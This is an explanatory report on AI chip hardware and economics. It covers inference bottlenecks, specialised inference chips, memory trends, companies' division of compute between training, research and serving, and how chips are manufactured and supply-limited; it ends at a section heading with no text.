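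This is why operators run these models on racks that pool the memory of many chips. Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect 72 GPUs over NVLink, and the software spreads the experts among them. Each GPU holds only a few experts per layer but receives tokens for them from the whole rack, so each time it reads an expert's weights from memory, it can use them for many tokens. SemiAnalysis measured the effect with the B200 and DeepSeek's R1 model, according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an article from a venture-capital firm. Each B200 generated 941 tokens per second in an eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a 72-GPU rack.

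Expert parallelism causes the same heavy traffic between chips in inference as it does in training. Ma and Patterson point out that messages during decode are small and frequent, so the delay in delivering each one matters more than bandwidth. In training, bandwidth matters more because the network carries huge blocks of gradients.

Nvidia describes software that overlaps this traffic with arithmetic so that the chips wait less. It reports that, when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a GB300 rack can serve up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as its older H200 GPUs. The test, AA-AgentPerf from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, replays recorded agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at a required speed. But Nvidia chose which comparison to publish, and the 20-fold maximum applies to one speed target.

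Software alone can make a comparable difference. In February 2026, AMD's MI355X GPU ran the model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second. By May, the same GPU reached 3,660 after programmers made three changes to an open-source inference program, according to Wing. Rankings of inference chips can therefore go out of date within months.

### Separate chips for prefill and decode

The two phases interfere with each other when they share a chip. A 10,000-token prompt occupies an H100 for at least 0.7 seconds, and if the chip processes it in one go, the other requests in the batch have to wait. The phases also call for chips with different strengths.

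Many operators therefore use separate chips for prefill and decode. The prefill chips have to send the KV cache to the decode chips, which takes about 66 milliseconds for the 10,000-token conversation over one 50-gigabyte-per-second InfiniBand card. That delay is tolerable, but the operator also has to predict how many chips each stage needs. If users suddenly send longer prompts, the decode chips may sit idle while prompts queue.

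Running the two phases on separate groups of chips is not always better. The researchers who built TaiChi, a serving system that Nexithon Technologies describes, found that sharing chips works best when the first token has to arrive quickly and the rest can be slower, while separate groups work best in the opposite case. TaiChi combines the two arrangements, and the researchers report that it completes up to 40% more requests on time than either one alone.

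So far, most systems that run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips use the same kind of GPU for both. In January 2026, Ma and Patterson wrote that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference. Companies instead adapted their training chips, for example by using fewer of them or giving them less memory. That has begun to change. Google's eighth TPU generation includes a version for inference, and Huawei has separate chips for prefill and decode.

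Amazon's Trainium3SR system, which it opened to a limited number of customers on 1 December 2026, combines two very different chips. A Trainium3 processes the prompt, and a new chip that holds the model's weights in on-chip memory generates the answer. By Amazon's own figures, reported by Computertrends, its coding model Ergo generates more than 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system.

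### Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

On-chip memory, or SRAM, is much faster than HBM, so a chip that stores all the weights there spends little time waiting for them. The American company Cerebras makes its CS-3 processor from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. The processor has 44 gigabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second, over 6,000 times that of the H100's HBM. It needs to perform only six operations per byte read from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with 590 for the H100.

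Groq's much smaller LPU now moves data at 150 terabytes per second, up from 80 in the version compared earlier, according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*. Since its deal with Groq, Nvidia can offer the design to customers who want fast decoding, alongside GPUs for prefill. Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Cerebras runs both phases on its wafers and that OpenAI is one of its customers.

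*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of AI chip, mostly by running programs on the hardware. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with few users, Cerebras took 23% of the H100's time per token, Groq took 30% and SambaNova's SN-40 took 49%. The Groq and SN-40 figures come from the companies' online services, because the researchers could not run the model on those chips themselves.

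A Cerebras wafer was about 4.4 times as fast as an H100, even though the wafer's memory bandwidth is thousands of times higher. Once memory is no longer the bottleneck, other delays must limit speed, such as moving data between parts of the wafer and running the layers in sequence.

SRAM holds far less than HBM. At 8 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model does not fit even in a whole wafer's SRAM. Golden and colleagues calculate that Groq's speed and energy use in decode are among the best of the eight when traffic between chips is left out, but not when it is counted, because such a model needs hundreds of Groq chips. In the same cost model, Cerebras does best with small batches, and H100s, AMD's MI300X and TPUs catch up with or overtake it as batches grow.

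Energy use depends on how busy the chips are. A Cerebras system draws 80% of its maximum power when idle, compared with about 20% for Nvidia's GPUs. By the researchers' estimate, the Cerebras system has to be busy at least 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s. A service whose traffic drops at night could fall below that.

Programming the chips was even harder. Getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half of work with the company, and only versions that Groq's engineers had prepared by hand would run. The comparison used Nvidia's H100 rather than its newer Blackwell chips, which have much larger and faster memory, so the specialised chips' lead may now be smaller.

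Ma and Patterson are sceptical of designs that rely on SRAM alone. They write that language models quickly outgrew the on-chip memory of both Groq and Cerebras, and that both companies later had to add external DRAM. Amazon's system and Nvidia's deal suggest a narrower role for SRAM chips, in which they generate answers for customers who pay for speed while other chips handle the rest of the work.

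Taalas, a Canadian start-up that AMD agreed to buy in 2026, builds one model's weights into the wiring of a chip, so the chip doesn't have to read them from memory. Its first chip runs Llama 3.1 8B. The KV cache still needs ordinary memory because it changes with every token. Switching to a new model requires new chips, which take months to manufacture. The design suits a model that a company expects to use unchanged for a long time, but such models are rare while better ones appear every few months.

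### More memory, and new kinds of it

The simplest remedy is to put more HBM on each chip, as chipmakers are doing. AMD's MI455X has 432 gigabytes, more than five times as much as the H100, and a bandwidth of 23.3 terabytes per second. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* reports that AMD also sells the MI450X, which has the same arithmetic speed and bandwidth but only 288 gigabytes. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the MI455X has room for about 110 conversations of 10,000 tokens and the MI450X for 66, so operators with shorter texts can save money by choosing the MI450X.

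HBM is expensive, however, and Ma and Patterson show that its price has been rising. Between 2023 and 2025, its price per gigabyte and its price per unit of bandwidth both rose by 35%. The price per gigabyte of ordinary DRAM roughly halved between 2022 and 2025. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of stacking more and denser memory dies in one package. All memory prices jumped in 2026 because of unexpected demand, but Ma and Patterson expect the two trends to keep diverging in the long run.

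They propose four directions for research. The most concrete is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash dies in the way that HBM stacks DRAM. They estimate that one stack could hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as an HBM stack, and deliver data just as fast. But reads take microseconds to start, compared with tens of nanoseconds for HBM, and repeated writing wears flash out. Flash therefore suits the weights, which never change during inference and are read in a predictable order, but not the KV cache, which grows with every token. In the 70-billion-parameter example, moving the weights to flash would free the H100's HBM for about 24 conversations instead of three.

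Two of the other ideas would move arithmetic closer to memory, either by putting small processors on separate dies near the memory or by stacking logic and memory together. Adding arithmetic circuits to the base of an HBM stack would not raise its bandwidth, but it would cut the power used to move data to between a third and a half of its current level. Stacks are hard to cool, but decode needs so little arithmetic that the logic could run slowly and produce less heat. The last idea is a network designed to keep delays short. Ma and Patterson suggest that when a message arrives late, a chip could use an earlier result if the answer would still be good enough.

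None of the four proposals makes arithmetic faster, which is consistent with the calculation for one H100. Only some of them have working hardware. SanDisk first proposed high-bandwidth flash, and the memory maker SK Hynix has joined its development.

### The Inference Performance Index

If memory and links matter this much, FLOP/s is a poor measure of how much inference a chip can do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. The index takes into account memory, links, arithmetic speed and support for short number formats. In the modelled workload, each request has 262,000 tokens already in the KV cache and about 1,000 new ones to process.

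That workload strains older chips. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a cache of 262,000 tokens would take up 86 gigabytes, more than an H100's entire memory. On the index, Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast, according to Nexithon Technologies. In a 72-GPU rack, the GB300 also scores about 1.9 times as high per chip as the B300, which uses the same silicon in eight-GPU servers.

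Li then applied the index to estimates of all the AI chips sold so far. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) reports that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The 90% range for the growth in inference capacity is 4.2- to 5.1-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and GB300, account for about 73% of the inference capacity but only half of the computing power.

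The index measures what the hardware could do, and real systems do less. When Epoch AI compared it with the actual speed of the model Kimi K3 on GB300s, the chips reached about half of the predicted output. The index also ignores how mature a chip's software is, which probably overstates the performance of Nvidia's rivals. The gap between old and new chips would be smaller for short questions with little cached text, so the 4.6 figure applies to long agent tasks, not to all inference.

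Growth will probably slow. Most of the jump came from the move from the H200 to the GB300, which has eight times the capacity per chip in the index. The next step, to Nvidia's VR200, is about 2.2-fold. Better memory and links still lower the cost of each token, which is one reason the price of a given level of AI capability keeps falling.

### Phones and cars

A phone that runs a language model has the same bottleneck on a smaller scale. Phones cannot use HBM, so they use low-power DRAM. Ma and Patterson list a typical 16-gigabyte module at 51 gigabytes per second and 3 watts. A model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits takes up 1.5 gigabytes, so the phone can read it 34 times a second and write at most 34 tokens per second. That requires about 0.2 trillion arithmetic operations per second, a small fraction of what a recent phone's AI circuits can do. Since a phone has only one user, it cannot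 use batching to share each read of the weights among several users' requests. Ma and Patterson think that putting arithmetic circuits inside the memory dies, which they consider impractical for large models in data centres, might work in phones because the models are small enough to divide up easily.

Self-driving cars have to run their models on board because a reply from a distant server could arrive too late, and the mobile connection could fail. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 3 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second. The chip processes all the pixels of each camera image together, so much of its work is closer to prefill than to decode, and arithmetic speed matters more than in a chatbot. The chip must be fast enough for the most crowded junction, but it is idle while the car is parked, whereas a data centre can fill such gaps with other customers' requests.

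## How AI companies divide their chips among the stages

AI companies have to divide a limited number of chips among training models, doing research for the next ones and serving customers. Few publish how they do this, so most of what outsiders know comes from estimates and, since early 2026, from the documents that AI companies file when they sell shares to the public.

### Final training runs

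The final training run is the one that produces a released model. Denain and Wu compared the cost of such runs with everything that three companies spent on compute for research and development (R&D). Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. Neither disclosed the cost of each final run, so Denain and Wu took the number of operations behind each model from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars:

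cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For nearly all the models, Denain and Wu assumed the H800's peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 25% utilisation, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP then takes 3.4 million chip-hours, which cost $6.7 million at $2 each. The same run costs $17 million at 15% utilisation and $3 per chip-hour, and $3.6 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour. Because the assumptions affect the estimated cost so much, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing a random value for each assumption from its range.

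Companies pay to develop a model months before they release it, so the study matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Models counted | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | GPT-4.5 and others | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | released in 2025 | 22.6% |
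| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | released October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |

The rest of the money paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The price of a final run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of developing a model. For example, DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 covers only the final run. If DeepSeek divided its spending like these three companies, it would have spent $25 million to $58 million on R&D compute in total.

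Three companies are a small sample, and the estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu estimated at between $5 million and $51 million. Without it, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% range of 6 to 24%. That is probably too low, because the calculation leaves out Hailuo's final run but still includes the research behind it. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its R&D total leaves out the servers it owns.

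The shares also measure spending rather than the amount of arithmetic done. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, through failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. If final runs reach 30% utilisation and experiments 15%, a company that spends 10% of its money on final runs does 18% of its arithmetic in them. Even with all these uncertainties, final runs would be the majority only if the errors were very large.

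### Research and inference

Epoch AI has also compared R&D compute with inference compute at three companies. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

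Compute of both kinds made up 70% of Anthropic's expenses, 57% of MiniMax's and 62% of Z.ai's. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures come from their listing documents, while the Anthropic figures come from press reports and are less certain. Epoch AI worked out Anthropic's inference cost from a reported gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. A 40% margin on $4.5 billion of revenue implies a serving cost of $2.7 billion.

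Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after R&D took more in 2024. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show that R&D cost $19.18 billion, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, and that the cost of revenue, which is largely inference, was $7.5 billion, as reported by Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. These figures do not show how the chips were divided, because R&D includes salaries. A journalist obtained the accounts and the Financial Times verified them, according to Zitron (2026) in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

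According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, down from at most 44% a year earlier. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and up to 7% went to free access for the public. The percentages are upper or lower limits because Anthropic runs all its chips as one pool and does not publish how it divides them.

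Serving took a smaller share even though revenue grew 14-fold. Anthropic attributes part of its rising revenue per dollar of compute to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute spending followed an older plan while sales surged. It also had more demand than its chips could serve, and Tom's Hardware infers that this shortage held down serving costs.

Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year, according to the research firm Sacra. About $5 billion of that went to short-term compute, which costs more per unit. The ratio of revenue to compute spending fell from 2.08 to 1.72. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's annual rate of compute spending at close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

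OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. In the first quarter it had revenue of $5.7 billion and a gross margin of 39%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. These figures imply that serving customers cost about $3.5 billion, more than Anthropic spent on serving in six months, although the two companies may not count the same costs.

Both companies have much larger plans. Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease total about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July, according to Stan's (2026) *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. In an earlier forecast, OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, with nearly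 $440 billion, or about two thirds, going to training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

### The world's stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The number of chips was also about 20 million, because chips slower than an H100 offset the faster ones. New chips take weeks or months to install, so about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of the year if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six.

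Nvidia's chips supply two-thirds of the computing power, or more than 13 million H100-equivalents. Google's TPUs supply almost 4 million, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei supply most of the rest. Huawei made about 6% of the chips sold in 2025, by number. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for particular chips could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The total includes retired chips but leaves out chips from smaller designers and those that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves.

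The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia began selling the H100 in large numbers after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

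If the total computing power ever sold grows 2.5-fold in a year, about 60% of it was sold in the last 12 months, so ignoring retired chips makes little difference. The total tripled in 2025, and Li's inference study found 2.6-fold growth in the year to mid-2026. If that pace held, the world would have roughly 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

### Owners and users

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

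The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic, until 2026, mainly from Amazon and Google. Of the five large owners, all but Meta rent out chips to other companies. The five also use chips in their own AI laboratories and to run products, such as the programs that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not rank these three uses because the companies disclose too little.

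For the five developers with the most compute, Epoch AI has estimated use directly. The figures include research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
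| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's statement that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power into a number of chips. An H100, together with its share of the server and network equipment, draws about 1,450 watts. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100s. One gigawatt can power about 690,000 H100-equivalents of the older chips or 1.2 million of the newer ones. OpenAI does not publish its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumed that the chips added each year resembled Nvidia's sales that year. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the power-based estimate.

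Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute. The range mostly reflects uncertainty about how much of the world's compute has been installed. OpenAI's 1.7 million is 11% of a world total of 16 million, but 14% of a total of 12 million. The estimate probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

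Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the working total if installation takes three months. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest, but says some of it likely went to smaller developers of language models and to companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other likely uses are recommendation systems and AI for images, sound, biology and robotics. Outside analysts estimated that recommendation systems used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025, although Meta has since moved towards frontier AI.

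These shares have probably changed a lot in a year. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, faster than the world's total grew, and the company planned to spend three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Anthropic has rented all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

### Why estimates of inference's share differ

Estimates of the share of the world's AI compute that goes to inference often disagree, and none can be very precise, because cloud companies do not publish what their customers do with rented chips. Even for a single company, the estimate depends on what it includes and which unit it uses.

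Company accounts count synthetic data and attempts for reinforcement learning as R&D, although generating them is inference. The same is true of Anthropic's own use of Claude. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, or 34% with free users. If half of the remaining 66% also went to generating text, for training or for Anthropic's staff, about two thirds of the company's compute would go to inference. That larger figure would be the relevant one for a chip designer deciding how much memory to include.

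Companies also differ in which computing costs they count. When Amazon or Google runs Claude for its own cloud customers, Anthropic pays for the chips and counts all the revenue. Until 2026, Microsoft paid for the chips when it ran OpenAI's models, and OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of the revenue. If OpenAI used half of its own compute for inference in 2025, and Microsoft's chips added another 25% to that compute, all for inference, the inference share for OpenAI's models would rise from 50% to 60%. OpenAI's audited accounts list serving costs of $7.5 billion for 2025, but the 33% adjusted gross margin that The Decoder reports implies about $8.8 billion.

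The estimated split also depends on whether it is measured in dollars, chips or FLOP. In 2025, demand for OpenAI's products exceeded expectations and the company had to buy expensive capacity at short notice, so inference took a larger share of its money than of its chips. Inference's share is much smaller in FLOP because memory limits its speed. If a company divides its chips evenly between training and inference, and training reaches 30% of peak speed and inference 3%, inference does only 9% of the arithmetic.

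Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but at the end of the year its data centres had about 74% as much power and their chips about 68% as much computing power. The gap may be partly due to timing, since the bill covers the whole year and the other two figures describe its last day. Anthropic also uses many Trainium chips and TPUs, which may be cheaper to rent than Nvidia's GPUs. Anthropic's power figure comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error in it.

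## How AI chips are made and what limits the supply

AI companies have to ration their chips because manufacturers cannot make enough of them. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), finance chief Colette Kress said customers' forecasts implied that revenue would double in the company's next financial year, which covers most of 2027. She expected growth of only about 70% because suppliers could not deliver enough parts for more.

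An AI chip passes through the factories of several companies before it reaches a data centre, and a shortage at any one of them delays the chip.

### From design to patterned wafer

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips but do not run the factories that make them. Their engineers describe what the circuits should do, then use electronic design automation software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, to turn that description into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them. They simulate the design and check it for errors before manufacturing starts. *How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) puts the design time for a leading AI chip at a year or longer, based partly on conversations with people in the industry. Google, for example, deployed its third and fourth TPU generations 15 months apart.

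The designer sends the layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all AI chips and has about 90% of the world's most advanced manufacturing, by Epoch AI's estimate. Foundries name each generation of their technology, or process node, in nanometres. A smaller number means more densely packed transistors, although it no longer matches any particular measurement on the chip. Nvidia's H100 and B200 use versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre node, and its new Rubin chips use the 3-nanometre node.

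TSMC builds chips on wafers of very pure silicon, 300 millimetres across. To make one layer, a machine deposits a thin film over the wafer, and another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the coating from a photomask, which works like a stencil. A developing step removes part of the coating, and an etching machine cuts away the film where the coating is gone. Other machines implant atoms that change how well the silicon conducts, or polish the surface flat for the next layer. TSMC repeats this cycle to form the transistors and then the many layers of metal wiring that connect them. An advanced wafer goes through hundreds of steps and typically spends three months or more in the factory, or fab.

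Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so EUV machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which weigh about 165 tons each. Most etching and deposition machines come from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

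### Yield

A speck of dust or a flaw in one step can ruin a die. The share of dies that work is the yield, and it depends strongly on their size. If defects land at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, a die with an area of *A* has *A* × *D* defects on average. The probability that it has none is

*Y* = exp(−*A* × *D*)

At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a die of 665 square millimetres averages 1.33 defects and has a yield of about 26%. A die of 400 square millimetres averages 0.8 defects and has a yield of about 45%.

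Large dies also waste more of the wafer's edge, because rectangles do not fill a circle. For a wafer of radius *r*, a common approximation for the number of whole dies is

*N* ≈ π*r*²/*A* − 2π*r*/√(2*A*)

A 300-millimetre wafer has the area of 106 dies of 665 square millimetres, but about 26 would hang over the edge, which leaves 80. Multiplying 80 by the yield gives the number of good dies. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for 0.064 defects per square centimetre, a lower rate discussed below.

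| Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield at 0.2 defects per cm² | Good dies | Yield at 0.064 defects per cm² | Good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | 143 | 45% | 64 | 77% | 111 |
| 665 mm² | 80 | 26% | 21 | 65% | 53 |
| 800 mm² | 65 | 20% | 13 | 60% | 39 |

Real yields are usually better than the formula predicts, because defects often cluster and designers build in spare parts. The H100's die has 576 tensor cores, but Nvidia switches on only 528, so it can sell many dies with a flaw in one of the others. For the B200, which has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, Epoch AI assumes a yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%. For a die of that size, the formula gives 60% at 0.064 defects per square centimetre.

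### Why designers join smaller dies

The table shows why designers split a large chip into pieces. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a wafer produces either 13 good dies of 800 square millimetres or 64 good dies of 400. The smaller dies make 32 pairs, each with the same total area as one large die, so the wafer produces about two and a half times as many chips. At the lower defect rate, the advantage is smaller, with 55 pairs against 39 large dies.

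The advantage depends on testing the small dies before joining them. If the manufacturer joined untested dies, both would work only 45% × 45% = 20% of the time, the same yield as the single large die. If it tests them first, a defect wastes 400 square millimetres of silicon instead of 800.

Lithography also limits how large a die can be. Current machines can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres) at once, an area called the reticle limit. The H100's 814-square-millimetre die is close to that limit. To give the B200 twice as much silicon, Nvidia had to join two dies. ASML's newest EUV machines, called high-NA, print finer patterns but expose only half the area, so chips made on them may have to be built from even smaller dies.

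Joining dies also lets a designer use an expensive process node for the arithmetic units and a cheaper, older one for parts that gain little from small transistors. But moving data between dies is slower and takes more energy than moving it within one.

### Memory stacks and packaging

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. They manufacture DRAM dies on their own wafers, thin them, stack them and connect the layers with through-silicon vias, which are vertical wires through the silicon. Every layer has to work, so if each layer of a 12-high stack joins correctly 99% of the time, only about 89% of the stacks are good.

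Memory makers design and test HBM for a specific accelerator. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia posts 14th straight record quarter a week after Huang's exit* explains that changing suppliers therefore requires new certification and design adjustments, so a chip designer that runs short cannot switch quickly.

Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them to reach HBM's speed. In TSMC's version, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), machines place the logic dies and HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with very fine wiring. The interposer then goes onto a substrate, a small and very precise circuit board that connects the package to the rest of the server. The manufacturer tests the finished package, partly at high temperature and voltage to expose weak parts.

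When a package fails, its dies and memory are lost too, because nobody can remove and reuse them. Epoch AI modelled the B200's packaging yield as between 65% and 95%. Packaging may have improved since then. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that TSMC makes CoWoS packages with 5.5 times the reticle area at yields above 98%.

Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta mount the packages on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. Cloud companies install the racks in their data centres.

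| Step | Main companies | Approximate timing |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | a year or longer |
| Logic wafers | TSMC | three months or more in the fab |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | ready before packaging starts |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with help from Amkor and SPIL | about 8 weeks before shipment |
| Servers and installation | Foxconn, Quanta and cloud companies | weeks to months |

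Epoch AI's supply estimates assume that logic dies are made 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, while the documentation for its component data uses 12 weeks. Either way, it takes many months to get from a decision to start more wafers to a working server. The final step can be fast. Nvidia's largest customers put its new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, twice as fast as the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

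### What a chip costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the total production cost and the largest items in it. Readers can reconstruct most of the other items from its published assumptions.

- **HBM:** 192 gigabytes at about $15 each cost $2,900.
- **Advanced packaging:** $1,100.
- **Logic:** a wafer costs about $17,000 and yields 39 good dies, so each die costs about $440 and the pair about $870.
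- **Everything else:** the remaining $1,500 or so covers parts lost in failed packages, power components, the circuit board, assembly and testing.

The dies that do the calculating therefore make up less than 15% of the manufacturing cost, and the memory makes up almost half. At this cost, Nvidia's gross margin on a B200 would be about 80%. The actual margin is probably lower, because Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems, and the $6,400 doesn't include research, software or networking.

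Epoch AI has also estimated how Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together divided their spending on components.

| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Logic | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

The shares are uncertain, and memory's share in late 2025 could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if all the costs were at the extremes of their ranges. But memory's share is clearly rising, because inference depends heavily on memory and newer chips are designed with more of it. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, while the B300 has 288. The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

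### Why the slowest step sets the pace

A B200 needs two logic dies, eight HBM stacks and one CoWoS package, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that in one quarter suppliers can provide 2.4 million good dies, 8 million stacks and packaging for 900,000 chips. There are enough dies for 1.2 million chips and enough memory for 1 million, but packaging limits output to 900,000. If packaging capacity then grows by half, output rises by only 11%, because there is only enough memory for 1 million chips.

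The bottleneck therefore moves as suppliers respond to it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces these shifts through 2025. The first severe shortage, in late 2024 and early 2025, was in packaging, when the four designers were using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC increased its CoWoS capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. As the new capacity opened, the four designers' share of output fell to 80–85%.

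HBM then became the component in shortest supply. The four designers increased their orders for chips with more memory, such as the B300 and TPU v7, and in the second half of 2025 they used nearly all the world's HBM. Chinese companies had bought large amounts in 2024, and the shortage would have been worse if new American export rules had not ended most of that trade just as American demand rose. In December 2025, a senior Micron executive quoted by Epoch AI called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry.

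Logic wafers were less of a problem in 2025, because AI chips used about 12% of the most advanced ones. Phones, personal computers and network chips used the rest, so an AI chip designer could get more by outbidding other customers. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia shipped 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips. If Nvidia had made 4.75 million, all of them B200s, the logic dies would have taken about 240,000 wafers, or 7% of a year's supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million, whereas the HBM would have cost $14 billion, or 43% of a market worth about $32 billion.

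### The shortages of late 2026

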